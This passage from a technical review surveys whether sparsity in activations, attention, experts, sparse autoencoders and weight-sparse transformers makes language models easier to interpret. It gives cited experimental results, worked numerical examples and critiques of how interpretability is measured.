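The shares, known as the softmax of x, add up to 1, so the neurons of a layer compete. The effect on a layer of four neurons depends on how the input is spread out:

| Before | After |
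|---|---|
| 4, 0, 0, 0 | 3.8, 0, 0, 0 |
| 2, 2, 2, 2 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 |
| 4, 1, 4, 1 | 1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02 |

The first two inputs are vectors of the same length. A factor with its own neuron passes through almost unchanged, while a factor spread over four neurons loses three quarters of its strength. Training should therefore tend to give important factors their own neurons.

Models that used SoLU on its own performed like ordinary models 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues fixed this by adding a normalisation step, LayerNorm, after the function. With it, SoLU models of up to 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 5 percent smaller and 5 percent larger.

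To compare readability, members of the team looked at 60 randomly chosen neurons from each of five SoLU models and five ordinary ones, without knowing which model a neuron came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading about 20 passages that activated it strongly. They marked a neuron as interpretable if one rule, such as "any phrase relating to music", explained at least 80 percent of its strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, about 60 percent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with about 35 percent of ordinary ones. In the largest model, with 64 layers, 42 percent of SoLU neurons passed, compared with 33 percent of ordinary ones, a difference of about five neurons out of 60 that could easily be chance.

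Some neurons were clear enough to check against their weights, which in a single-layer model show directly which next tokens a neuron makes more likely. One neuron seemed to respond to base64, a way of writing data as strings of mixed letters and digits. Its weights did raise the probability of such strings and lower that of common English words. Larger models had separate neurons for the word "die" in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, and one for numbers that count people.

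#### What the normalisation lets through

The repair also weakens the case for SoLU. LayerNorm subtracts the average from a list of activations and divides by their standard deviation, so it removes any difference in overall size. The outputs (4, 4, 0, 0) and (0.4, 0.4, 0, 0) both become (1, 1, −1, −1). If SoLU has shrunk a factor because it was spread over several neurons, and nothing stronger is active, LayerNorm restores it to full size. The sum in SoLU's formula even cancels out completely:

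LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x × exp(x)).

Normalisation removes the overall shrinking of the activations before they reach the later layers. A person who reads the activations before normalisation may dismiss small values that the model uses.

To check whether this happens, one member of the team sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". After the normalisation, weak activations were much more likely to come from unrelated text. This was an informal check of one neuron by someone who knew which passages were which. But performance also fell when SoLU suppressed spread-out factors and recovered when LayerNorm could restore them, which suggests the same thing. Elhage and colleagues conclude that SoLU probably makes some factors easier to read while hiding others, which could give a reader a false sense of having understood everything. They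 still consider it an improvement, because it let them read neurons in early layers, which they had failed to do in ordinary models.

They later became more pessimistic about their test. It uses only strong activations, but a neuron that has one meaning when strongly active can have several when weakly active. They had hoped that a neuron's strong activations would be a good guide to its weak ones, but further experiments made this seem less likely, especially for designs that try to give strong activations a single meaning. SoLU is such a design, so the rise from 35 to 60 percent may overstate how many neurons have a single meaning.

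#### Selective units may not be important ones

A neuron with one clear meaning may still contribute little to what the model does. A neuron that responds only to buses is easy to label, but if its outgoing weights are close to zero, the label explains little about the model's output.

In 2020, Leavitt and Morcos tested whether units with a clear meaning are also important to image classifiers. They measured each unit's class selectivity, or how differently it responds to different classes, and added a term to the training loss to raise or lower it. Networks could lose much of their selectivity with little or no drop in accuracy, and some became more accurate. Raising selectivity reduced accuracy. Selective units were therefore neither necessary for good performance nor a sign of it.

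A unit can have a single meaning without being selective for one class, since a unit for "wheels" responds to several classes. But the finding is evidence against treating the percentage of neurons that are readable as the percentage of the model that has been explained. SoLU's raters judged what a neuron responded to, and only ablation or the outgoing weights can show whether the model uses that neuron. The base64 neuron passes that check, but most of the rated neurons belonged to deeper models, where the outgoing weights can't be interpreted as directly.

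#### A fixed vocabulary of codes

Tamkin and colleagues proposed codebook features, which remove the small leftover activations that make SoLU hard to trust. According to Gao and colleagues' survey of intrinsic methods, the method approximates a layer's activations by combining a few vectors from a learned codebook. Training minimises both the usual error in predicting text and the error of the approximation. The codes are part of the model, so whatever the approximation leaves out can't reach later layers through the codes.

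This removes one way that information could be hidden in the activations, but others remain. There are about 2 × 10¹⁹ ways to choose 8 codes from 1,000, so the meaning of a code could still depend on which others accompany it, just as pairs of units could stand for extra factors in the toy networks. Many of the codes were nevertheless interpretable, without anyone labelling concepts in advance. According to the survey, the results come from fairly small language models and a limited set of tasks.

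### Attention

An attention layer contains several heads that work in parallel. For each token, a head scores the tokens it can draw on, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and computes a weighted sum of those tokens' representations. The standard conversion is again softmax, which never gives an exact zero. Sparsemax, an alternative, subtracts the same amount from every score and replaces negative results with zero, choosing the amount so that the weights still add up to 1. For the scores (1.0, 0.6, −0.5), softmax gives (0.53, 0.35, 0.12). Sparsemax subtracts 0.3 and gives (0.7, 0.3, 0).

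#### Sparse weights over mixed representations

The zero doesn't show that the third word had no influence, as Meister, Lazov and colleagues explain in *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?* (2021). The weights apply to internal representations, each of which may already contain information from many words. In "not good", the representation at "good" may already include the "not", so attention can give "not" a weight of zero even though the word reverses the prediction.

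To test this, they trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design that reads text in order, to classify two collections of reviews by sentiment and one of newsgroup posts by topic. They measured how mixed each representation was by how evenly the input words influenced it, on a scale from 0 (a single word) to 1 (all words equally). The averages ranged from 0.46 to 0.93. Sparsemax barely changed them in most cases, and the largest drop was from 0.73 to 0.63.

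They then varied the sparsity of the attention and looked at how much each input word affected the output. Sparser attention did not reduce the influential words to a small set. On film reviews, attention weights already matched the importance of words only weakly, and the match became weaker as attention became sparser. One possible reason is that a model trained with sparse attention learns to mix more information into the few representations that still receive attention.

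Their measures of importance are imperfect, as they acknowledge. The main one uses gradients, which measure the effect of small changes to a word's vector, not of removing the word. They also mention an earlier study by Treviso and Martins in which sparse attention did help on a different test of explanations. But the argument about mixing doesn't depend on the measure, and it applies whenever sparse attention sits on top of layers that have already combined the words.

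#### Closing connections in every layer

Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, made attention sparse throughout the model to find out which connections carry information between tokens. In a small transformer trained to add two-digit numbers, ordinary attention gives correct sums but spreads information from every digit over all positions. With sparse attention, the first layer looks up the two digits to be added, and the second looks up the carry only when there is one.

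For real language models, they started from finished ones and continued training. Like Louizos and colleagues, they used random gates, but each gate acts on a possible connection between two tokens and is either fully open or fully closed. The model's own attention scores set the probability that it opens. Training minimises

expected number of open gates + λ × (prediction loss − target loss),

and adjusts λ as it goes. While the loss is below the target, λ falls and the pressure to close gates dominates. When the loss rises above the target, λ grows until prediction recovers. Designers usually fix the sparsity or its price and accept whatever loss results. Here they fix the loss and get as much sparsity as it allows.

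| Model | Open connections | Loss before | Target loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 0.22% | 3.48 | 3.50 |
| OLMo, 7 billion parameters | 0.44% | 2.25 | 2.29 |

Both models ended within 0.01 of their target losses, which correspond to perplexities about 2 and 4 percent higher than the original models'. In a text of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, fewer than ten connections per head stay open. The researchers didn't use a top-k rule because even k = 1 would force every token to keep one connection in every head, far more than the model needs.

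They counted how many heads it took to reproduce 90 percent of a model's preference for the right answer. To continue a repeated string of letters, the sparse version of GPT-2 needed 9 heads, down from 61. Most of the nine showed a familiar copying pattern, in which each token draws on one earlier token at a fixed distance. Across all tasks, sparse models needed 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections.

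The reduction in attention heads used per task is smaller than the reduction in connections, but it is better evidence that the computation itself became more concentrated. Training directly minimised the number of connections, and removed more than 99 percent of them in GPT-2, so circuits with fewer connections were to be expected. Nothing in the training rewarded using fewer heads for a task.

In their other experiment, they studied how factors in one layer influence factors in another, using separate networks that imitate the feedforward layers. For the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", five heads in the sparse model accounted for 80 percent of the influence of the factors for "large" on the answer "small", compared with more than forty in the ordinary model. Because closed connections need no analysis, computing each map of these influences took several minutes instead of several hours.

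#### Does the older objection still apply?

Sparse attention in every layer addresses part of the objection from Meister and colleagues. Their classifiers could freely mix information from different words before the sparse step, but Draye and colleagues restrict that mixing too. A reader can trace the open connections back through the layers to find the routes by which a word's content could have reached the output.

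A closed gate doesn't cut off all influence, however. The method applies the gates after the softmax, whose weights depend on the scores of all tokens, including those behind closed gates. If the third token in the earlier example has a closed gate, the other two keep their weights of 0.53 and 0.35. But if the third token changes and its score rises from −0.5 to 1.0, those weights fall to 0.37 and 0.25, although none of the third token's content gets through. This may seldom matter in practice, but it means the map of open connections doesn't show every influence.

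This sparsity is learned, like the sparsity from a penalty on activations, so an unusual text might open many more gates. An open connection also shows that information moved, but not what the information was. Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as complete explanations.

### Experts

A mixture-of-experts layer replaces one large feedforward layer with several sub-networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, runs the few with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the scores. For example, if the router scores are (2.0, 1.5, 0.2, −1.0) and two experts are allowed, only the first two run for that token. If a softmax over their two scores sets the weights, they are 0.62 and 0.38.

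The statement "expert 1 and expert 2 handled this word" is short enough to look like an explanation. It would be informative if each expert dealt with one topic, but little in ordinary training leads to that.

One obstacle is load balancing, which makes the division of work among experts depend on the amount of each kind of text as well as its meaning. An expert that receives few tokens wastes memory and learns little, so designers usually train the router to spread tokens evenly. Suppose eight experts each receive an eighth of the tokens. If chemistry makes up 1 percent of the text, most of the tokens sent to a chemistry expert would have to be about something else. Everyday prose, at 50 percent of the text, would take up four experts.

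The other obstacle is the size of the experts. In a large model, one expert can contain thousands of neurons, enough to handle many unrelated topics. *Sparsely gated tiny linear experts* (Schug, 2026) points out that current models of this kind still use billions of parameters for each token. Choosing two experts from eight gives only 28 combinations, so nearly all the processing specific to a token has to happen inside the experts.

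Designs that aim at readability deal with these obstacles in three main ways, according to the survey by Gao and colleagues:

- **Sparser experts.** MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts, so that few neurons are active even within the experts that run.
- **Many more experts.** MONET builds hundreds of thousands of tiny experts per layer, in the hope that each will match a single factor.
- **Routing by meaning.** Other designs give the router information about the task, or group the experts by families of languages.

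MONET can have so many experts because it assembles them from shared parts. For example, pairing parts from two lists of 512 makes 262,144 experts. This sharing also makes the experts harder to interpret, because each part belongs to 512 of them and they are less independent than their number suggests. The survey also warns that very large numbers of experts make training sensitive to the router, which may leave many experts hardly used. Researchers have mostly tested such designs on small and medium-sized models.

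#### Experts with one neuron each

Schug takes the idea to its limit, with experts that consist of a single neuron. The output of the layer for a token z is

Σᵢ gᵢ (w_inᵢ · z) w_outᵢ,

where w_inᵢ and w_outᵢ are the incoming and outgoing weight vectors of neuron i, and gᵢ is the weight from the router. In each of several parallel groups, gᵢ is nonzero for exactly eight neurons. A shortcut makes the choice cheap. Every neuron corresponds to a pair of entries from two lists of scores, so choosing among a million neurons takes only 2,000 scores. In Schug's largest models, less than 0.1 percent of the parameters in these layers are active for any token.

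The neurons have no activation function. Once the router has chosen them and set their weights, the rest of the layer is a linear map, which mathematicians have good tools to analyse. Leaving the function out also improved performance. A model with 1.2 billion parameters reached a perplexity of 18.2 without an activation function, and between 20.6 and 21.1 with ReLU or a similar one. Given equal computation, models with the sparse layers also predicted text better than models with dense feedforward layers. The sparse models don't necessarily train faster, because current chips are built for dense calculations.

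The evidence on readability comes from a much smaller, four-layer model trained on simple children's stories. Schug treated each token's list of router weights as a record of the neurons in use and compared these lists across stories. Names had lists similar to one another, as did forms of "to be" and punctuation marks. For "dog" in one sentence, the closest matches included a bunny, a kitten and a mouse. For "wore", even the closest matches were distant and had no obvious connection to it.

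Schug also ran the model on prompts such as "The turtle was", which the stories often continue with "slow". Replacing the router weights with those from a prompt about a different noun shifted the prediction towards that noun's adjective. The effect was moderate, and replacing the weights at the noun had a stronger effect than replacing them at the word before the prediction. So the choice of neurons carries some of the model's information about the noun, and the fingerprints are more than a by-product.

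These results concern groups of neurons and don't show that any one neuron has a clear meaning. The clusters are also weaker evidence than they look, because the router computes its scores from the token's representation. If names already have similar representations, as they often do in dense models, they will almost automatically get similar fingerprints. Analysing a dense model in the same way would show how much the sparse layer adds. The design also shifts the difficulty of explaining the layer to the router, because the choice of neurons is the layer's only nonlinear step. A reader can follow what the chosen neurons do but still has to find out why the router chose them.

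Some evidence supports the general idea that more sparsity among experts helps. Schug cites work by Herbst and colleagues, who found that neurons inside experts tend to have fewer meanings when a smaller share of the experts is active.

### Which placements gave measurable gains?

| Where the sparsity is | Measure | Dense | Sparse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word vectors (SPINE) | intruders that people found | 23–26% | 68–75% |
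| Neurons (SoLU, 1–40 layers) | neurons rated interpretable | about 35% | about 60% |
| Neurons (SoLU, 64 layers) | neurons rated interpretable | 33% | 42% |
| Attention in text classifiers | match with important words | weak | weaker |
| Attention in all layers of GPT-2 | heads needed for copying letters | 61 | 9 |
| One-neuron experts | clusters of similar words | not compared | present |

Sparsity made single units easier for people to interpret most of all in word vectors, which are also the easiest case. Each word has one fixed vector, whereas a neuron responds to whole passages and passes its output to later layers. For neurons, the gain was moderate, faded in the largest model, and was measured with a test that its designers now doubt.

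Sparse attention produced both the clearest failure and the most convincing success. The main difference seems to be how much of the network was sparse. When only one step was sparse, the mixing could happen elsewhere, but making all attention layers sparse left less room for it. The successful experiment improved circuit size but did not test whether people could predict the model's behavior by reading its attention heads.

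The measured gain from using experts is in performance, which still matters because people are more likely to use a readable design if it performs no worse than the alternative. But counting active experts is little help in understanding what they represent until someone compares them with the neurons of a dense model. Dense models may also be harder to beat than they seem. Schug mentions evidence that researchers can sometimes extract sparse circuits from ordinary dense feedforward layers without changing the model.

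Barez and colleagues conclude from SoLU that constraining one part of a network may not remove the benefit of storing many factors together, so the factors end up stored together elsewhere. The same explanation fits several of these cases. In SoLU models the factors ended up in the small activations, and in the text classifiers they probably ended up in the representations beneath the attention. Barez and colleagues see this as a reason to constrain the whole network at once, for example by making nearly all of its weights zero.

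## Can a sparse code be fitted after training instead?

A sparse autoencoder fits a sparse code to the activations of a trained network without changing the network, whereas SoLU, sparse attention and small experts all change it. Sparse autoencoders have become a standard way to look for factors in language models and are the main alternative to building sparsity into the network.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

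Researchers choose one place in a model, such as the output of a middle layer, and record the list of activations there, h, for a large amount of text. They then train a small network with two layers. The encoder turns h into a longer list z, and the decoder tries to rebuild h from z:

z = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc)  
ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Each entry of z is the activation of one unit of the autoencoder, which should stand for one factor. The decoder's weights for that unit form its direction, the pattern it adds to the rebuilt list. The directions together are called a dictionary. It has more entries than h, so there is room for factors that the model stores in superposition. Training minimises

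‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ.

The left-hand term, the reconstruction loss, is the squared error of the rebuilt list. The other term is an L1 penalty, since ReLU keeps every zᵢ from being negative. Designers usually fix the length of every direction at 1 so that training can't lower the penalty just by rescaling. In *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders*, Shu, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain that an autoencoder could memorise its training data without the penalty, but that too strong a penalty loses information.

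A top-k autoencoder replaces ReLU and the penalty with the top-k function, so training minimises only the reconstruction loss.

Suppose that three units of a language model have the activations h = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4) at a word in a French quotation. An autoencoder with four units multiplies h by each unit's direction to see how well they match:

| Unit | Direction | Match | z with L1 | z with top-2 |
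|---|---|---|---|---|
| inside a quotation | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| French | (0, 0.6, 0.8) | 3.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| computer code | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| legal text | (0.8, −0.6, 0) | 0.52 | 0 | 0 |

Both codes have the same two active factors. The top-2 code rebuilds h exactly, because 2.0 × (1, 0, 0) + 3.0 × (0, 0.6, 0.8) = (2.0, 1.8, 2.4). In the L1 code, an encoder bias of −0.6 removes the weak match for legal text but also shrinks the two correct values. The rebuilt list is (1.4, 1.44, 1.92), with a squared error of 0.72. Training with λ = 1.2 still pushes the encoder toward the L1 code, because its total loss is 0.72 + 1.2 × 3.8 = 5.28, compared with 1.2 × 5.0 = 6.0 for the exact code. This shrinkage is one reason many designers have moved from L1 penalties to top-k.

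Researchers, not the autoencoder, supply the labels in the table. They collect the texts that activate a unit most, or check which output words its direction makes more likely.

### What autoencoders found in large models

The best-known results are from 2023 and 2024, on models that are now old. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* (2023) decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 factors. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) reported that such factors scored higher on average than neurons in automatic ratings of interpretability.

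*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) then applied the method to a commercial model, training dictionaries of about 1, 4 and 34 million units on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token. One unit responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images, although the dictionaries were trained only on text. When the researchers held it at ten times its highest normal activation, the model described itself as the bridge. Another unit responded to mistakes in computer code, and raising it made the model predict an error message for correct code. These experiments are good evidence that the model uses the directions of both units, but the researchers had picked units with clear meanings.

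A large dictionary may also contain many units that do nothing. In the one with 34 million units, about 65 percent were "dead", meaning they never activated in a sample of 10 million tokens. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found ways to prevent most dead units. They trained a top-k autoencoder with 16 million units on GPT-4, and only 7 percent were dead.

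In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) used an automated system to describe every unit in autoencoders with about 32,000 units. They scored each description by how well it distinguished passages that activate the unit from passages that don't. The average score was 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8.

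Automatic ratings can be too high. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues describe a unit that responds only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", yet the explanation "stop" gets a high score on one widely used measure. A more serious problem is that autoencoders fitted to language models with random, untrained weights can also yield plausible descriptions, according to work by Heap and colleagues cited in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026). A clear label is therefore weak evidence that a model uses the factor.

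### Transcoders

An autoencoder describes the activations at one place but not how a layer computed them. A transcoder takes a layer's input and predicts its output through a sparse list of units, so its weights also show which inputs lead to which outputs. Draye and colleagues used transcoders to trace the factors for "large" to the answer "small". In a cross-layer transcoder, each unit can also add to the outputs of later layers, which shortens the chains that a reader has to follow. Barez and colleagues report that when such a system's predictions replaced the outputs of all the feedforward layers in an 18-layer language model, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only about 50 percent of prompts. Researchers can make the modified model match the original exactly on one prompt by copying the original attention patterns and normalisation values and adding a correction at each layer,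 but the transcoder doesn't explain the copied values or the corrections. Training also takes a lot of computation. A set of cross-layer transcoders for a model with 9 billion parameters took about 3,844 hours on H100 graphics processors.

### What the reconstruction leaves out

The dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the activations. The model could list all the London boroughs, but even the largest dictionary had units for only about 60 percent of them. Rare factors were the most likely to be missing. The team estimated that capturing a factor that appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion working units.

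Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues measured the effect of the error by replacing GPT-4's activations with the autoencoder's reconstructions. GPT-4 then predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10 percent of its computation. The same autoencoder scored 98.2 percent on an older measure, which compares the harm done by the reconstructions with the harm done by setting all the activations to zero. Zeroing the activations does so much harm that even a poor reconstruction scores well.

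A sparse autoencoder can reconstruct its input well without finding the right factors. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) tested four leading designs on artificial data with known factors. Three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the factors while explaining about 71 percent of the variance. Factors may be easier or harder to recover from real models, but nobody can run the same check there, because the true factors are unknown.

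### Different runs find different factors

If an autoencoder finds the factors that a model uses, training it again from a different random starting point should give the same ones. Paulo and Belrose paired the units of independently trained autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if both their encoder weights and their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, two autoencoders for a small language model, Pythia 160M, shared 42 percent of their units. Autoencoders with 131,000 units for Llama 3 8B shared only 30 percent.

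More training runs reduced the share of unmatched units only slowly. After nine runs on the small model, about 35 percent of a typical autoencoder's units still had no match in any of the others. Some of these had clear meanings, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, so any single dictionary would lack some interpretable units. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a list of the factors "truly used" by the model. Autoencoders with an L1 penalty were more stable than those with top-k.

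Gerasimov and colleagues reported more hopeful results after training 96 top-k autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and estimating how often each unit reappears. Most units recurred in nearly every run or in almost none, and the average rate was about 75 percent. This average is probably higher than in the earlier study partly because the dictionaries were smaller, with 16,384 units, and the test compared only directions.

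Removing the stable units also did much more damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions than removing the unstable ones. Unstable units were active less often, so the team removed four of them for every stable one to make the comparison fair. Descriptions of unstable units mentioned word fragments in 38.9 percent of cases, compared with 11.3 percent for stable units.

Their explanation resembles the problem of rotated axes in toy networks. The unstable directions from different runs lie in roughly the same region of activation space, but each run divides that region differently. On artificial data, autoencoders also found the right region but not the individual factors inside it.

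As a remedy, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units of several autoencoders, removed near-duplicates, and built a new dictionary from the units that recurred most often. After brief further training, this dictionary explained almost as much variance as an ordinary one, and its units were much more reproducible. It also remained competitive on a standard set of interpretability tests.

However, *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the units that matter most to the model can be the least reproducible. In an autoencoder for GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important units failed to recur across training runs. This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding about stable units, because that finding concerns averages over large random groups, which 50 extreme units would not change much. But a reader who wants to know what the model depends on would look at those 50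 first.

### Factors that split or absorb one another

The units also depend on the size of the dictionary. In the smallest of three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet, a single unit stood for San Francisco. The middle dictionary had two more specific units in its place, and the largest had eleven. This is called feature splitting. It can be useful, for example when a unit for the word "bank" splits into one for investment banks and one for river banks. But it means the number of units in a dictionary doesn't show how many factors the model has.

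Feature absorption is more troublesome, because it lowers the sparsity penalty. Suppose the model represents the word "short" with two perpendicular directions of strength 1, one for "starts with S" and one for the word itself. If each direction has its own unit, z has an L1 norm of 2. If the unit for "short" combines both directions, a single activation of 1.41 rebuilds the same list. The code is sparser and just as accurate, but the unit labelled "starts with S" is zero for a word that starts with S, so anyone using that unit as a detector would miss the word without warning.

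*When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) explains how a common benchmark measures absorption. If the main unit for "starts with S" misses three of ten words that start with S, and other units cover those three, the absorption score is 30 percent. The score tends to be high when only a few units are allowed to be active at once, so the shortest descriptions can also have the least reliable labels.

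Matryoshka autoencoders reduce the problem by requiring small subsets of the dictionary to rebuild the activations on their own. The smallest subsets therefore tend to hold general factors. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* now includes autoencoders trained this way.

### Google DeepMind's practical test

In work published in 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind looked for a task on which autoencoders would beat simpler tools. They tried to detect harmful requests to the chat model Gemma 2 9B. The test included unfamiliar jailbreaks (tricks for getting a model to comply with such requests) and harmless prompts that looked harmful. They expected a detector based on a few of an autoencoder's units to work better on unfamiliar prompts, because it would have fewer chances to pick up irrelevant patterns.

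A linear probe, which is a single weight vector trained on the model's ordinary dense activations, generalized better than detectors built from the autoencoder's units. The probe reached an AUC of 0.999 on the unfamiliar prompts. A detector using one unit couldn't even fit the training data. Detectors using about 20 units were almost perfect on familiar kinds of prompts but did worse than the probe on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoder further on chats closed only about half the gap.

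Part of the problem was information lost in the reconstruction. Probes trained on the reconstructed activations scored about 0.002 lower than ordinary probes on familiar prompts, but 0.04 to 0.05 lower on unfamiliar ones. A reconstruction can therefore seem nearly perfect on familiar prompts and still omit information needed for unfamiliar ones.

The autoencoder was useful for checking the data. One of its best units for separating harmful from harmless prompts seemed to respond to question marks, which revealed that only the harmless examples contained questions. The team corrected such flaws before the comparison, which probably helped the linear probe too. Smith and colleagues concede that "harmful intent" may not be a simple combination of factors, in which case even a perfect autoencoder could have failed. They still gave fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority.

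Similarly, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods did about as well as autoencoders even at spotting misleading patterns and poor data. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they add that future designs might still be more useful than current ones.

These tests measure how well a method finds something already defined, which gives probes the advantage. A probe needs labelled examples of what it should detect, while an autoencoder can find things that nobody had thought to label. Barez and colleagues recommend using probes for known targets and autoencoders for discovery. Google DeepMind has continued to release autoencoders, and *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) provides them, along with transcoders, for every layer of the Gemma 3 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters.

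### An approximate description or an exact one

The activations of the original model equal the reconstruction plus an error:

h = ĥ + e.

The autoencoder explains the reconstruction ĥ, but the model computes its output from the original activation h, so the information that determines the output may be in the error e. Replacing h with ĥ removes this doubt, but it also creates a different model, and in the case of GPT-4 a much worse one.

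A sparse network has no such error, because the activations and weights that a person reads are the ones that produce the output. The list of units and connections is therefore exact, but the labels that people give them may not be. For example, most of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse language models still lacked a reliable short rule.

This difference also affects how to interpret results that vary with the random seed. If two dictionaries fitted to the same model disagree, neither can be treated as the definitive list of that model's factors. Two sparse networks trained from different starting points may also have different units, but they are different models, and each network's weights describe it correctly.

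The main advantage of autoencoders is that they work on models already in use. Anyone with access to a model's activations can fit one without changing the model's answers, then discard it and try a larger dictionary. Built-in sparsity has to be in place before or during training, and it can reduce accuracy or require more computation for every answer. Draye and colleagues made attention sparse in finished models, but this required further training that changed the models, so the connections left open are exact only for the new versions. A sparse model is at best indirect evidence about a dense one unless there is some bridge between the two.

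Some recent methods combine the approaches. Barez and colleagues describe work that trains a language model further around a fixed autoencoder, so that its activations become sparse sums of the dictionary's directions. Miller and colleagues (2026) train the model and the autoencoder together, under a rule that keeps the directions perpendicular. Each list of activations then has only one possible code, which removes much of the ambiguity that makes ordinary dictionaries vary between runs. But these methods lose the main advantage of fitting a code afterwards, because the explanation applies to a retrained model, not the one people were already using.

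## What do weight-sparse transformers look like inside?

The exact description a sparse model offers is useful only if the remaining connections are simple enough to follow. Earlier experiments with image classifiers and small networks had suggested that removing weights isn't enough, and that how training removes them matters too.

### Pruned units and visible modules

Frankle and Bau pruned an image classifier. One of their hypotheses was that surplus weights obscure a simpler network, so removing them should make more units match recognisable concepts. To check for a match, they compared the part of an image where a unit is most active with the part labelled, for example, "bus". If the unit's area covers 100 pixels, the bus covers 300 and the overlap is 50, the two cover 350 pixels in total and the unit scores 50/350, or 14 percent. They set a low threshold, counting a unit as interpretable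 if it scored above 5 percent.

They removed a fifth of the remaining weights at a time. After each round, they restarted training from an early point, which gave the units a chance to learn something new, but most didn't. With 89 percent of the weights gone, nearly 80 percent of the units that had been interpretable still were, and about 70 percent of those matched the same concept as before. The number of interpretable units didn't rise, and it began to fall when accuracy did.

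Pruning affects how the connections are arranged. *Pruned Neural Networks Are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) defines a module as a set of neurons connected strongly to each other and weakly to the rest. Small image classifiers that had been trained and pruned were more modular than random networks, often even when the random networks had equally sparse weights.

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, trained networks whose modules a person can see in a drawing. They gave every unit a position in space and minimised

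task loss + λ Σ (length of the connection × |weight|),

with a similar term for the biases. An ordinary L1 penalty charges the same for a weight of 0.5 wherever it leads. With this penalty, the same weight adds 1.5 to the sum over a distance of 3 and only 0.5 over a distance of 1, so training tends to keep strongly connected units close together. From time to time, the program also swaps two units in a layer, along with all their weights, if this lowers the penalty. A swap changes the drawing but not the function that the network computes.

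One of Liu and colleagues' networks had to compute two formulas with no inputs in common, and it split into two separate parts, one for each formula. Another computed sums of x₁², x₂² and x₃², and one of its layers kept three active units, one for each square. A third network added numbers on a clock with 59 hours. It formed three modules, but removing any one of them reduced accuracy from 100 percent to between 15 and 34 percent, which Liu and colleagues compare to majority voting. Modules that look separate in a drawing can therefore depend on each other to produce a correct answer.

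The penalty lowered accuracy on handwritten digits from 98.5 to 98.0 percent. On one formula it raised the error about elevenfold, though from a very low level. The drawings make the networks look sparser than they are, because the lines for small weights are too thin to see. All the tasks were toy problems, and the team left large language models to future work.

### Training with a limit on weights

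In November 2025, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI published their study of weight-sparse language models. The models closely follow the design of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and most have eight layers. They learn to predict the next token of Python code. Larger OpenAI models wrote the training data, which consists of 25 billion tokens of fairly ordinary code and 10 billion tokens of especially simple, repetitive code. The researchers hoped the simple code would make interesting circuits easier to find in small models.

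Training starts with all weights nonzero, and the number allowed to stay nonzero falls steadily over the first half of the run, to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. After each step, the training procedure keeps only the largest weights and sets the rest to zero. It does this to the biases and the weights that turn tokens into numbers, as well as to the layers in between. Each neuron and attention channel keeps at least four nonzero weights, because units with very few connections tend to stop working.

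The models are wide, so each unit has fewer connections for a given number of nonzero weights. If a matrix joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others and has 10,000 nonzero weights, each unit has an average of 10 connections. With 2,000 units in each layer and the same number of weights, the average falls to five. Separate units can then perform separate functions without any increase in the total number of connections.

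A milder rule keeps only the largest quarter of the activations at each layer's input, intermediate computations and output. Some activation sparsity helped, but too much worsened the trade-off between performance and circuit size.

The model has one dense part, a table with an entry for every pair of tokens, which adjusts the prediction based only on the latest token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries. It is easy to interpret despite its size, because each entry makes one token more or less likely to follow another. Because the table stores which tokens often occur together, the sparse layers don't have to.

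Gao and colleagues also tried the random gates of Louizos and colleagues on a toy language task. When the sparsity penalty was strong, the gates often set every weight to zero and learning stopped, so the team had to cap the penalty. Even then, models trained with the gates predicted slightly worse at every level of sparsity than models that kept only the largest weights.

### Nodes and edges

A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, and every layer reads from this list and adds its results to it. Each position in the list is a *residual channel*, and most of the models have 2,048 of them. A feedforward layer reads some channels, computes its neurons' activations and writes to some channels.

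An attention head computes three short lists of numbers for each token, called a query, a key and a value. The head multiplies a later token's query by an earlier token's key, which determines how much the later token draws on the earlier one. The value is the information the head then carries from the earlier token to the later one. The heads in these models are small, with 16 channels each in most experiments.

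Gao and colleagues define a *node* as a single number of one of these kinds:

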